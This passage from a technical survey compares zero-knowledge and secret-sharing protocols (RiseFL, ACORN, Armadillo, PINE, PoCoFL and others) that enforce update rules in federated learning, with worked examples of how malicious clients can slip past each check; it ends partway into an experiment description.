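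In RoFL, the clients have by then committed to their masks. Ma and colleagues point out that the simulator would need a secret way to open those commitments to different values. ElGamal pairs don't allow this because each pair fits only one value and mask. RoFL therefore has no proof of privacy against a malicious server, though this doesn't mean an attack would succeed. Ma and colleagues add that other aggregation protocols could still be secure in this setting. They claim privacy for their own system only against a server that follows the protocol.

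Even a complete proof would cover only the aggregation step. Bell and colleagues describe an attack in which the server sends crafted models to particular clients and extracts their updates from the total. They assume in their security proofs that this attack does not happen, but suggest that clients could compare hashes of the models they received before continuing. The same precaution would make sense in RoFL.

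The two papers also differ on how the server responds to cheating clients. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards an update with an invalid proof and flags the client. Ma and colleagues class RoFL among the systems that have to abort the aggregation once they detect a cheater. The accounts do not differ on wrong masks, where the server has to abort because it can detect only that the sum is wrong.

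RoFL's proofs only let the server check the clients' updates, so the clients can't check the server's work. The server could accept an oversized update from a favored client, deliberately leave out a hospital, or announce a model that wasn't computed from the total.

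## Cheaper size proofs: random projections, compact commitments and shared secrets

In RoFL, a client sends two group elements for every coordinate of its update and proves several statements about each pair. The client can reduce this work by proving statements about a thousand summary numbers instead of a million coordinates, or by committing to the whole update at once. It can also skip commitments and split its update into shares for several parties, who check it together without seeing it. All of these methods enforce a norm bound, so they stop the same attacks as RoFL and fail to stop the same backdoors. They differ in how exact the bound is, whom the clients have to trust, and what happens to the round when somebody cheats.

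### Estimating the length from random projections

A random projection multiplies each coordinate of an update by a random number and adds up the products. The result is usually large if the update is long. With the random numbers 0.5 and −1.2, client A's update (2, 1) gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while client C's (60, −60) gives 30 + 72 = 102. RiseFL, the system presented in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), uses such projections to limit the length of hidden updates.

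A single projection can be small even when the update is large. The update (120, 50) has length 130, but its projection on (0.5, −1.2) is 60 − 60 = 0. RiseFL therefore uses $k$ random vectors (usually 1,000 or more) and sums the squared projections.

The sum of squares has a known distribution. Let the entries of each random vector $a_t$ be independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The projection $\langle a_t, u\rangle$ of an update $u$ is then a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is 0 and its variance is the sum of the squared coordinates, $\|u\|^2$. Dividing the projection by $\|u\|$ therefore gives a standard normal variable. With $k$ independent vectors,

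$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle a_t, u\rangle^2 = \|u\|^2 \cdot X$$

where $X$ is a sum of $k$ squared standard normal variables. By definition, $X$ follows the chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $k$. Neither the direction of the update nor the number of parameters affects $X$.

The server accepts an update if the sum is at most $B^2\gamma$. Zhu and colleagues choose the cutoff $\gamma$ so that $X$ exceeds it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so an honest client whose update has length $B$ or less practically never fails. For $k$ = 1,000 the cutoff is about 1,702. With $B$ = 3, the limit on the sum is 9 · 1,702, or about 15,300. A's update has squared length 5, so its sum is around 5,000, while C's sum is around 7.2 million.

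### Why the client has to commit first

A client that knew the random vectors in advance could pass the check with an update of any length by choosing one whose projections are all zero, like (120, 50) in the example. To find such an update with $k$ vectors, it would solve $k$ linear equations with one unknown per model parameter. With a million parameters and 1,000 vectors, the client could still choose 999,000 numbers freely and scale the result to any length.

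In RiseFL, the clients therefore send their commitments first. The server then broadcasts a random number, and everyone hashes it together with all the clients' public keys to get a seed for the random vectors. The hash also protects the clients from the server. If the server could pick the vectors, it might set all of them to (1, 0, …, 0), and the size test would show whether the client's first coordinate is small. Deriving the vectors from a seed also saves the server from sending a thousand vectors, each as long as the model.

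The client has to prove its statement about the projections without revealing them. It commits to coordinate $j$ as $y_j = g^{u_j} w_j^{\,r}$, with a different public element $w_j$ for each coordinate but the same secret random number $r$ for all of them. Anyone can combine these commitments into a commitment to a projection:

$$\prod_j y_j^{\,a_{tj}} = g^{\langle a_t,u\rangle}\, h_t^{\,r}, \qquad h_t = \prod_j w_j^{\,a_{tj}}$$

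Exponents have to be whole numbers, so RiseFL multiplies the random entries by 2²⁴ and rounds them. The server loosens the limit very slightly to allow for the rounding. The client then proves, much as in RoFL, that each projection is small enough not to wrap around when squared, that each square is correct, and that the sum of the squares is below the limit. For a million parameters, this takes a thousand range proofs instead of a million.

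All clients use the same $h_t$, so the server computes these values once and sends them out. A dishonest server could send false values, so each client checks all $k$ of them in a single equation with random weights. This check is the largest part of the client's proof work, and the number of computationally heavy group operations it needs grows slightly more slowly than the model. However, the client still commits to every coordinate separately, so its total work and upload remain proportional to the model's size.

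### What the looser test lets through

An update of length $cB$ passes if $X$ is at most $\gamma/c^2$. The chi-square distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom gives the following pass rates.

| Length of the update | $X$ must not exceed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 1,702 | All but about 1 in 3 · 10³⁸ |
| $1.2B$ | 1,182 | 99.99% |
| $1.3B$ | 1,007 | 57% |
| $1.5B$ | 756 | About 1 in 700 million |
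| $2B$ | 426 | About 1 in 10⁶² |

The slack exists because the server must almost never reject an honest client. $X$ is typically within about 45 of its mean of 1,000, so a cutoff near 1,000 would reject about half of the honest updates of length $B$. Raising the cutoff to 1,702 prevents almost all of these rejections but also lets somewhat longer updates through.

Zhu and colleagues state this as a relaxed guarantee. A function $D$ measures how far an update breaks the rule, here as its length divided by $B$. Another function $F$ gives the highest probability that an update with a given $D$ can pass. In an exact system, $F$ is practically zero whenever $D$ exceeds 1. In RiseFL, $F$ is close to 1 when $D$ is just above 1, then drops steeply as $D$ grows. Honest clients stay in the total except with negligible probability.

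An attacker who knows this will send an update of size about $1.2B$ every time. A larger update does more damage if it passes but is more likely to be rejected. According to Zhu and colleagues, the expected damage peaks at 1.24 times what an exact limit would allow. This peak falls to 1.13 times with 3,000 random vectors and 1.08 times with 9,000.

This is a small drawback, since operators can only choose $B$ roughly. An operator who needs a firm ceiling can set $B$ lower. For example, with 1,000 vectors and a limit of 2, an update of length 3 has a 1 in 700 million chance of passing, but honest clients have to shorten any longer updates to 2.

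### Why RiseFL needs an honest majority

To read the total, the server needs the sum of the clients' random numbers $r$. RiseFL computes this sum with Shamir secret sharing. Each client picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is its number, and gives every client the polynomial's value at a different point. Suppose A's number is 5 and its polynomial is $5 + 3x$. The three clients receive its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. B's number is 3 and its polynomial is $3 + 4x$, so its shares are 7, 11 and 15. Each client adds the shares it holds, which gives 15, 22 and 29. Any two of these sums determine the line $8 + 7x$, whose value at 0 is 8, the sum of the secrets, without revealing the 5 or the 3.

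Each client secret-shares only one number, however large the model is, but has to send a share to every other client. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, RiseFL uses polynomials that take $f + 1$ shares to reconstruct, so the malicious clients can't reconstruct anyone's secret, even with the server's help. The honest clients must be able to reconstruct the sum without them, so at least $f + 1$ clients must be honest. This requires a majority of honest clients, or $f < n/2$.

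A malicious client might hand out wrong shares or falsely accuse others of doing so. Each client therefore publishes values that let recipients check their shares and report any that fail. If a client accuses more than $f$ others, or more than $f$ others accuse it, the server removes it, because neither can happen to an honest client. With fewer accusations, the server asks for the disputed shares in the clear and checks them itself. It also removes every client whose size proof fails. The remaining clients add up only the shares that came from remaining clients, so the round finishes without the removed ones.

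The threat model in Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), the final version of the paper, includes a server that departs from the protocol to spy on clients. But if more than $f$ clients collude with such a server, they can reconstruct an honest client's $r$ and read its update. Weak registration therefore threatens privacy too, since the server could add fake clients until it controls enough shares. This is less of a concern among hospitals that know one another than among anonymous phones.

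### One commitment for the whole update

ACORN, the 2023 protocol on which WhiteCloak builds, keeps the limit exact and shrinks the commitments. The client uses a separate public element for each coordinate but multiplies everything into a single group element:

$$C = h^r\, g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_\ell^{x_\ell}$$

In the toy group with multiplication modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11, let $g_1 = 2$, $g_2 = 3$ and $h = 4$. Client A commits to (2, 1) with randomness 5 and gets 2² · 3 · 4⁵, which is 6 modulo 23. Client B commits to (1, 2) with randomness 3 and gets 2 · 3² · 4³, which is 2. The product of the two commitments is 12, which is also the commitment to the sum (3, 3) with randomness 8. In a standard elliptic-curve group, such a commitment takes 32 bytes whether the update has two coordinates or a million.

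The server can't decode a total from it, though, because all the coordinates share one group element. The client therefore also sends its update under ordinary masks, as in plain secure aggregation, and commits to its total mask. It then proves that the vector it sent is the sum of the committed update and the committed mask. Like RoFL's check values, the commitment to the mask ties the masked vector to the update in the proof.

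The clients must still prove that the committed masks add up to the total mask that the server removes. The server multiplies the mask commitments and divides out the total mask it knows. If the masks add up correctly, only a power of $h$ is left, and its exponent is the sum of the clients' random numbers. No single client knows this sum, but the clients can jointly prove knowledge of it. Each client answers the same challenge in a Schnorr protocol using its own random number, and the server adds the answers and checks the total with one equation. The clients can't derive the challenge by hashing, because they would all need to see the same messages first. Instead, the server commits to a challenge before they begin.

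### Turning a loose proof into an exact bound

To prove that every coordinate lies in an interval, RoFL breaks the coordinates into binary digits. Bell and colleagues use sums of squares. Suppose again that coordinates must lie between −8 and 7, so that after adding 8 the result $v$ must lie between 0 and 15. This is true exactly when $v(15 - v)$ is not negative. A theorem of Legendre implies that every positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of three squares. The client can therefore prove that $4v(15-v) + 1$ is positive by finding numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

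$$(2v - 15)^2 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 226$$

A's coordinate 2 becomes $v$ = 10, and 25 + 14² + 2² + 1² = 226. C's coordinate 60 becomes 68, and 121² = 14,641 already exceeds 226, so adding more squares cannot give the required total.

But the proof system only checks the equation modulo a prime. Modulo 1009, C can choose $a$ = 24, $b$ = 12 and $c$ = 0. The left side is then 15,361, which is 226 plus 15 times 1009, so the equation holds modulo 1009. To rule this out, the client also has to show that each of the four numbers is below $\sqrt{p/4}$ in absolute value. Their squares then add up to less than $p$, so the sum cannot wrap around and the equation holds for ordinary whole numbers. For $p$ = 1009, this threshold is 15.9, and C's 121 is far above it.

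The first range proof now depends on a second, but the second can be very crude. With the primes that ACORN uses, the threshold is around 2¹²⁴, while an honest client with 16-bit coordinates has numbers of about 2¹⁶. A proof that accepted numbers up to a billion times too large would still be good enough.

An approximate proof that uses random projections fills this role. It works as follows for a long vector of all the coordinates and the extra numbers.

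1. The client commits to the vector and to 128 random numbers that will serve as masks.
2. A hash of the commitments determines 128 random vectors with entries 0, 1 and −1. An entry is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 a quarter of the time each.
3. The client computes the 128 projections, adds the masks and publishes the results.
4. The server checks that all the results are below a threshold, and the client proves that it computed them correctly from the committed numbers.

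Suppose one entry of the committed vector is enormous. Each projection omits this entry with probability 1/2, adds it with probability 1/4 and subtracts it with probability 1/4. The three possible results differ by more than the permitted range, so at most one of them can pass, and the projection passes with probability at most 1/2 whatever the other entries are. All 128 projections pass with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Sometimes publishing a result would reveal something about the vector, so the client starts again with new masks. Ma and colleagues, whose Armadillo system uses the same method, put the average at 2.7 attempts.

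Honest vectors pass this check and vectors with an entry above a much larger threshold fail, but those in between may pass or fail. For a million coordinates, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about five million. This gap would make the check useless as a size limit, but ACORN uses it only to prevent wraparound, which leaves room for a gap of about 2¹⁰⁷. The equation then enforces the exact limit. RiseFL relies on its random projections for the limit itself, so it needs a thousand of them with finely graded entries, and it still lets through updates of size $1.2B$.

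Proving a limit on length takes only four extra numbers for the whole vector, compared with three for every coordinate in the interval proof. Lagrange proved that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so the client finds four whole numbers whose squares add up to $B^2$ minus the squared length of its update. For A's update and $B$ = 3, the difference is 9 − 5 = 4, and the four numbers are 2, 0, 0 and 0. If the update were longer than 3, the difference would be negative, and squares of whole numbers can't add up to a negative number. The length proof is slightly slower than the interval proof in RoFL, but takes only about a third as long in Armadillo.

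### Finishing the round when somebody cheats

In ACORN-detect, one of ACORN's two variants, the server stops the round if a proof fails or the masks don't add up. A wrong total never reaches the model, but one persistently malicious client can prevent training.

Ma and colleagues also found a flaw that can appear even when every client is honest. The joint proof about the masks needs an answer from every client whose commitment went into the product, so if one phone loses its connection between committing and answering, the check fails and the server abandons the round. Their repair collects the answers in a separate step before the server decides whose updates count, which adds one round of communication. They also say their objection to RoFL's privacy claim applies to ACORN-detect, although Bell and colleagues say the full version of their paper contains a security proof.

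ACORN-robust removes cheaters and continues the round. It finds them by comparing the commitments of clients that share a mask, called neighbours. Two malicious neighbours could coordinate false commitments, so clients must commit to their share of the randomness before they learn who their neighbours are. Removing one client can also reveal problems with others, so the server repeats the procedure. The number of repetitions grows logarithmically with the number of clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that a round with 1,000 clients usually finishes within 9 exchanges if 1% of them are malicious and within 13 if 10% are.

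To remove a cheating client's update from the total, the server recovers all of that client's masks, which also lets it read the update. A dishonest server could falsely accuse honest clients of cheating to read their updates. Bell and colleagues therefore prove ACORN-robust secure only for the case where the server follows the protocol.

The number of exchanges matters on phones because some phones drop out during each one. If a protocol can tolerate losing 10% of its clients in total, it can lose 3.3% in each of three exchanges, but only 1.1% in each of nine. With nine, the server therefore has to wait longer for stragglers in each exchange, almost twice as long in simulations by Ma and colleagues.

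Armadillo always needs three exchanges. Each client encrypts its long update with a short key, in such a way that the sum of the encrypted updates decrypts with the sum of the keys. For one coordinate $x$, the client sends

$$y = A s + e + \Delta x$$

where $A$ is public, $s$ is the secret key, $e$ is a small random error that protects the key, and $\Delta$ is a public scale large enough to keep the error away from the data. In a toy version, let the modulus be 1009, $A$ = 17 and $\Delta$ = 100. The honest values 2, 1 and 2, with keys 30, 12 and 50 and errors 1, −1 and 2, become 711, 303 and 43. Their sum is 48 modulo 1009. The keys add up to 92, and 17 · 92 is 555 modulo 1009. Subtracting 555 from 48 gives 502, which rounds to 5 times 100, so the total is 5. In the real system, $s$ has 256 entries however long the update is.

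The remaining task is to add up the short keys. A committee of 512 randomly chosen clients, called decryptors, handles this.

1. Each client sends its encrypted update, its size proof and encrypted shares of its key for the decryptors. It also proves that it encrypted the update correctly and that the shares belong to the key it used.
2. The server drops clients with invalid proofs and forwards the shares. Each decryptor compares its shares with the clients' commitments and complains about any that don't match.
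3. The server announces a final list of clients. The decryptors add up the shares of exactly those clients and return the sums, from which the server recovers the total key.

The complaints ensure that all the decryptors use the same list of clients. Suppose C sends a correct share to one decryptor and a wrong one to another. If the first added the shares of A, B and C and the second added only those of A and B, the sums would not belong to the same polynomial and the server would recover a meaningless key. A decryptor could invent a complaint to get an honest client removed, so it must reveal the disputed share and prove that it decrypted it correctly. The server can then check whether the share contradicts the client's commitment.

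Some decryptors may still return false sums in the last step. Shamir shares allow error correction because the correct sums all lie on one polynomial, so a few wrong ones can be identified. With 512 decryptors, this works if the fraction that drops out plus three times the fraction that cheats stays below about one half.

Like ACORN-robust, Armadillo protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could forward an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. The decryptor would then truthfully complain about the mismatch, which would reveal the share. Clients do more computation than in ACORN-robust because they must prove that their encryption errors are small. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and tested it with up to about 16,000 parameters.

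### Proofs meant to resist quantum computers

All the commitments in RoFL, RiseFL, ACORN and Armadillo depend on exponents being hard to recover. A large quantum computer could recover them with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. A client with such a machine could open its commitments to different values and so prove that an oversized update was short. This forgery requires having the machine during training. Privacy is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and break them later. In RoFL, for example, the eavesdropper could recover the masks from the check values, and then the updates.

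*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) replaces these tools with lattice-based ones. Its proofs rest on the Ring Learning with Errors problem, which amounts to solving linear equations between polynomials when the results contain small errors. Researchers know of no efficient quantum algorithm for it. Armadillo's encryption is also lattice-based, but its commitments and proofs aren't, so the system as a whole isn't quantum-resistant.

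LZKSA adds seven specialised zero-knowledge proofs to the 2020 aggregation protocol with logarithmically many masks per client. They show that a client used its masking keys correctly and that its update respects a limit on its largest coordinate, its length, or its similarity to a reference direction. If a client's proof fails, the server can exclude that client from the current round and later ones. Lu and Lu report that generating a size proof in LZKSA takes about a thousandth of the time it takes in RoFL or ACORN. If that holds up, LZKSA would combine quantum resistance with faster proof generation, which is unusual for lattice-based proofs.

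### Checking an update in shares

Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, uses no commitments. The client splits its data into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers, which together check that the hidden data obey a rule. Addition is easy because each server can add its own shares, but multiplication, which a length check needs for squaring, is harder.

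In Prio, the client does the multiplications and the servers test all of them at once. For A's update (2, 1), the line $f(x) = 3 - x$ passes through 2 at $x = 1$ and through 1 at $x = 2$. Its square, $h(x) = (3 - x)^2$, therefore passes through 4 and 1 at those points, which are the squares the servers need. The client sends the servers shares of $h$. The servers can compute shares of $f$ at any point, because finding a line through given points only involves additions and multiplications by known numbers. They pick a random point, say 5, and check that $h(5)$, which is 4, is the square of $f(5)$, which is −2.

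Suppose C shares (60, −60) but supplies an $h$ that gives 1 for both squares. This $h$ differs from the true square of C's line, and two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. If the servers compare them at a point picked at random from a huge range after C has sent its shares, they will almost certainly detect the mismatch. Prio adds shared random numbers so that the servers can make the comparison without learning $f(5)$, which would reveal something about the update.

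EIFFeL, a 2022 system by Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, gives the role of Prio's servers to the clients. Each client secret-shares its update with all the others, who check it and report to the central server. EIFFeL can check any condition that a circuit can express, and it tolerates a limited number of malicious clients and dropouts. In the version that Zhu and colleagues implemented for comparison, fewer than a quarter of the clients may be malicious.

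The main obstacle is the amount of work each client must do. To prevent wraparound, a client sends every other client a share of every binary digit of every coordinate, and it also checks everyone else's update. Bell and colleagues estimate that a client's computation grows with the size of the model times the square of the number of clients. Ten hospitals with a small model might manage this, but five hundred phones could not.

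PINE, the protocol inside VeilFL, again uses two servers but makes their check more efficient. Guy Rothblum, Eran Omri and colleagues published it in 2024. The servers check the sum of the squared coordinates, so they need the binary digits of that one number instead of every coordinate's. They rule out wraparound with random projections whose entries are 0, 1 and −1, as in ACORN's approximate proof. The limit on the update's length is exact, apart from a small probability of error, and for updates with many coordinates the check adds only a few percent to the communication. Sharing the update also takes little communication, since the client can send one server a short seed from which that server generates its whole share.

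If a check fails, the servers discard that client's shares and add up the rest. They don't have to repair masks or consult a committee. But the two servers can read every update if they combine their shares, and a malicious server can corrupt the total or let a bad update through.

### Are independent servers hard to find?

Lycklama and colleagues object to such designs because servers that do not collude are hard to find in practice. Ma and colleagues consider it rarely realistic for a company to run both servers and keep them isolated from each other, and say that involving an outside operator adds engineering work and operational risk. They note that industry has consistently used a single server for federated learning. Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, likewise argue that two independent aggregators may be unrealistic in most applications,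 and they propose protocols with one.

Independent servers do exist, however. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from exposure-notification apps. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, ran one server, and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other. The Internet Engineering Task Force has since set up a working group to standardise this kind of aggregation, and engineers have written a draft specification for PINE.

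The pandemic system collected short lists of counts for public health, which made it easier to recruit a public institute as a partner. A keyboard company training a model with millions of parameters over thousands of rounds would need a partner willing to do far more work for a commercial product. So the objection is strong for companies with phone apps and weaker for hospitals, because a university or health agency could plausibly run the second server.

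Single-server systems also depend on participants not colluding. RiseFL needs an honest majority of clients, and Armadillo needs a mostly honest committee. A server that controls registration can undermine both assumptions by enrolling fake clients. Participants may find it easier to judge whether two named institutions would collude than whether most of several hundred anonymous phones are genuine.

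In the following table, $\ell$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of clients in a round, $k$ the number of random vectors in RiseFL, and $c$ the number of decryptors in Armadillo.

| System | Limit on size | Trust assumption | Client's work grows with | Response to a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiseFL | Approximate: $1.2B$ passes, $1.5B$ almost never does | Most clients are honest | $\ell$ group operations and $k\ell$ ordinary multiplications | Server removes it and finishes |
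| ACORN-detect | Exact | Only a limited share of clients collude | $\ell \log n$ | Server abandons the round |
| ACORN-robust | Exact | As for ACORN-detect, and the server follows the protocol | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | Server removes it after extra exchanges |
| Armadillo | Exact | Server follows the protocol and few decryptors cheat | $\ell + c$, or $n + c$ for a decryptor's extra duties | Server removes it within three exchanges |
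| EIFFeL | Exact, and other rules are possible | Only a limited share of clients are malicious | $\ell n^2$ | Server removes it and finishes |
| PINE | Exact, for length | The two servers do not collude, and both check honestly | Roughly $\ell$ | Servers discard its shares |

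## Proving that an update meets a richer rule

A norm bound limits an update's size, but not its direction or the data behind it. With a limit of 3, client A's honest update (2, 1) passes, and so does its opposite, (−2, −1). A policy proof can enforce a rule that distinguishes the two, without proving every step of training. Existing systems check the direction of the update, the performance of the resulting model, or the contents of the training data. An attacker who knows the rule can get around each of these checks to some extent.

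### Agreement with a reference direction

Suppose the server holds a small trusted data set and computes its own update $g$ on it. Cosine similarity compares the direction of a client's update $u$ with that of $g$:

$$\cos(u, g) = \frac{\langle u, g\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|g\|}$$

The cosine similarity between an update and $g$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With $g$ = (2, 2), the honest updates (2, 1) and (1, 2) both score 0.95, (−2, −1) scores −0.95, and client C's (60, −60) scores 0.

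In LZKSA, Lu and Lu let a client prove that the cosine similarity of its hidden update meets a set constraint. If the constraint is a positive minimum $c$, a proof can avoid division and square roots by showing that

$$\langle u, g\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle u, g\rangle^2 \ge c^2\,\|u\|^2\,\|g\|^2$$

Because $g$ is public, $\langle u, g\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates. As with length proofs, the client must also rule out wraparound.

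An attacker who knows $g$ can add a harmful component to an update that otherwise agrees with $g$. With $c$ = 0.5, the update may point up to 60 degrees away from $g$, and the part perpendicular to $g$ can be 87% as long as the whole update. A higher $c$ leaves less room for a backdoor but also excludes more honest clients whose data are unusual.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, use the similarity to set each client's weight. They adopt the rule of FLTrust, a robust aggregation method in which client $i$ gets the score $s_i$ and contributes the rescaled update $h_i$:

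$$s_i = \max(0, \cos(u_i, g)), \qquad h_i = s_i\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i$$

The model then moves by $\sum h_i / \sum s_i$ times a learning rate. In FLTrust, the server computes the scores from updates it can read. In ByzSFL, each client computes its own score, encrypts $s_i$ and $h_i$, and proves with Groth16 that it followed the formulas and encrypted the results correctly. One server adds up the encrypted values and another decrypts only the sums, so the two must not collude.

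The rescaling makes a separate norm bound unnecessary, because no $h_i$ is longer than $g$. In the example, A contributes (2.4, 1.2), B contributes (1.2, 2.4), and C's (60, −60) gets a weight of zero. With a learning rate of 1, the model moves by (1.90, 1.90).

But every client needs $g$ to compute its score, so C can use $g$ to choose its update. If C sends (60, 0), which is 45 degrees away from $g$, its score is 0.71 and it contributes (2, 0). The model then moves by (2.15, 1.38). In general, the part of $h_i$ perpendicular to $g$ has length $\|g\| \cos\theta \sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the client's update and $g$. This length is greatest at 45 degrees, where it is half the length of $g$.

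An attacker who aims an update at 45 degrees to $g$ can still have more than negligible influence. Fan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary update would have very low similarity and therefore negligible influence, but this holds only for an update chosen without regard to $g$. They report no poisoning experiment showing how much damage an attacker who does use $g$ can do over many rounds. The method also depends on trusted data that represent what the model should learn, which a server may not have for a rare disease.

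The reported proof times are hard to explain. For a digit recogniser with 19,000 parameters, a client took only 1.27 seconds to generate its proof on a desktop computer. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same proving software, on a newer machine, took 12 seconds for a circuit with about 298,000 constraints, the individual equations that a proof checks. At that speed, a client could prove about 32,000 constraints in 1.27 seconds, or fewer than two per parameter. Checking the encryption of even one parameter takes far more constraints than that, because it involves raising numbers thousands of bits long to large powers.

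The timed circuit therefore probably omitted the encryption. If so, C could prove a correct score for (2, 1) but encrypt (60, −60). The detailed protocol also lists only $g$ as a public input to the proof, which would have to refer to the encrypted values as well to prevent this substitution. The timings for whole rounds are inconsistent. One table gives 13 seconds for a model of this size with two clients, while a comparison with other systems gives 38 seconds for ByzSFL and 131 for RoFL with a limit on length.

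### Performance on chosen or shared data

Another kind of rule tests the model that an update produces. The client commits to a data set $D$ and proves that

$$L(w_t + u;\, D) \le \tau$$

where $L$ is the model's average error, called the loss, and $\tau$ is an agreed maximum. The circuit has to run the model once on each example in $D$, which is much less work than proving all the steps of training.

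The rule is weak if the client can choose $D$ freely. In the earlier two-parameter model, both parameters start at 0. After C's update (60, −60), the model predicts 120 for the inputs (1, −1). C can commit to a single invented example with those inputs and the target 120, which gives a loss of 0.

The server could prevent this by choosing one test set for everybody. Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *ZK-HybridFL*, argue against a public test set because it covers only a limited variety of data. They add that models repeatedly tuned to it may reveal information about the clients' training data. Their system has no central server. Clients publish their models on a shared ledger, and each one tests its model $W$ on a private batch that it didn't use for training in that round. It commits to both and gives a Groth16 proof that

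$$Y = I(W, D_{\text{test}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \ell = L(D_{\text{test}}, Y)$$

Here $I$ runs the model, $Y$ is the list of predictions and $\ell$ is the loss. The client publishes $Y$ and $\ell$ but keeps the test batch private.

ZK-HybridFL uses the loss to rank models. A client that adds a model to the ledger first picks some recent entries at random, checks their proofs and links its own entry to those with the lowest loss. Entries gain weight as others build on them, and those with enough weight feed into the global model. To save time, clients keep training while they generate their proofs. They have two rounds before a failed proof leads to a formal challenge.

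A client can raise its place in this ranking by picking an easy test. It commits to its test batch after training, and the relation doesn't check that it drew the batch at random. An attacker can try its model on all the data it holds, commit to the examples with the lowest loss, and rank above honest clients. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that the basic proof doesn't prevent some subtler attacks, such as submitting a trivially small or practically unchanged update, and add proofs against these.

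VerifBFL, another blockchain-based system, has clients prove the accuracy of their models. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, so a client that can choose the test data can inflate it in the same way.

Even a test on genuine data can miss a backdoor. Nijsse and colleagues measured this effect on a shared detector for attacks on water plants. Under plain averaging, poisoned training data reduced the detector's recall on the targeted attacks (the share of attack readings it flagged) by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points. Its overall F1 score did not fall, so requiring a minimum F1 score would not have revealed the poisoning.

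### PoCoFL: separating the rule from the proof

Each of these systems builds one rule into its protocol, but in PoCoFL the participants choose the rule. George and colleagues designed it for groups such as hospitals that have to show regulators how they trained a model. An auditor can later repeat all the checks from the public record without seeing patient data. Under current EU law, the relevant requirements for high-risk AI take effect in December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

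A federation using PoCoFL makes three separate choices:

- The setting fixes who takes part, what each round looks like and what clients remember between rounds.
- The policy is a yes-or-no test on public and private values, such as "the loss on the committed data is at most 0.5".
- The cryptography consists of the commitments, proof system and any encryption used to check the policy.

Because a policy doesn't specify a proof system, the federation can later switch to a quantum-resistant one without rewriting its rules. It can also use the same policy in several settings. Separate policies govern what clients send and how the server combines their updates.

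PoCoFL has three security properties. Update admissibility means an update counts only if it comes from the stated client, belongs to the current round and model, and satisfies the policy. Aggregation correctness means the server used every update in the public record exactly once, with the agreed rule and weights. This property doesn't guarantee that every submitted update reached the record. Policy-relative privacy means that if two private data sets both satisfy the policy and lead to the same public values, nobody can tell from the proof which one the client used.

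George and colleagues prove the first two by showing that any violation would require a valid proof of a false statement. The third holds because the proofs are zero-knowledge and the commitments hide their contents. It protects only what the policy keeps private, and in three of the four versions they built, the update itself is public, so anyone who reads it could try the reconstruction attacks described earlier.

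### The four versions and how to evade their rules

In ordinary federated learning, the client commits to its data $D$ and its update $u$. It then proves that the updated model's loss on $D$ is at most $\tau$ and that the number of examples it reports equals the size of $D$. This prevents a client from claiming more examples than it committed to. But the rule as described doesn't require the examples to be different, so a client could still give its update more weight by committing to the same record fifty times.

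**Continual learning.** Here the model learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. The client keeps the model from its last accepted round, $w^{\text{ref}}$, and a number $F_j$ for each parameter that measures how strongly the parameter affected that model's predictions. It proves that

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j F_j\,(w_j - w_j^{\text{ref}})^2 \le \tau$$

where $w$ is its new model and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda$ = 2 and importance values of 10 and 0.1, changing the first parameter by 1 adds 10 to the sum, while the same change to the second adds only 0.1. A norm bound would treat the two changes alike. The client also proves that it computed the next round's importance values correctly from its new model and committed data.

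This rule doesn't restrict a client's first update. All the importance values start at 0, so the sum is 0 whatever the client sends, and even (60, −60) passes. The rule would therefore never limit a phone that takes part only once. An attacker who takes part again can keep the values near 0 by committing to examples that its model already classifies correctly with near certainty, because the formula for $F_j$ gives almost 0 for such examples.

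**Personalised learning.** Each hospital adapts the shared model to its own patients but keeps the adapted model $v$ private. In the version that George and colleagues tested, it starts from the shared model $w_t$ and looks for a $v$ that minimises

$$L(v;\, D) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v - w_t\|^2$$

The hospital proves that the gradient of this expression at $v$ is nearly zero, so $v$ is close to a minimum or another flat point. It also proves that, up to rounding, its public update is $\eta\lambda(v - w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The proof doesn't depend on how the hospital found $v$.

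C can also satisfy this rule with invented data. In the two-parameter model with $\lambda = \eta = 1$, a single example with inputs (1, −1) and target 150 gives a minimum at exactly (60, −60), and the update is then also (60, −60).

**Encrypted updates.** The client encrypts its update and proves that the encrypted vector's length and largest coordinate are within given limits. Three aggregators must cooperate to decrypt the total. This is the only version that hides individual updates, and its client policy is an ordinary norm bound. The framework allows richer rules on hidden updates, but George and colleagues didn't build a version that enforces one.

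### What the policies did to learning

George and colleagues tested the first three policies on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients and 100 rounds. In two rounds, 20% of clients replaced their models with one that always answers 0. They compared runs that excluded policy-breaking updates with runs that accepted every update. They checked the policies directly, without generating proofs, and repeated each comparison five times.

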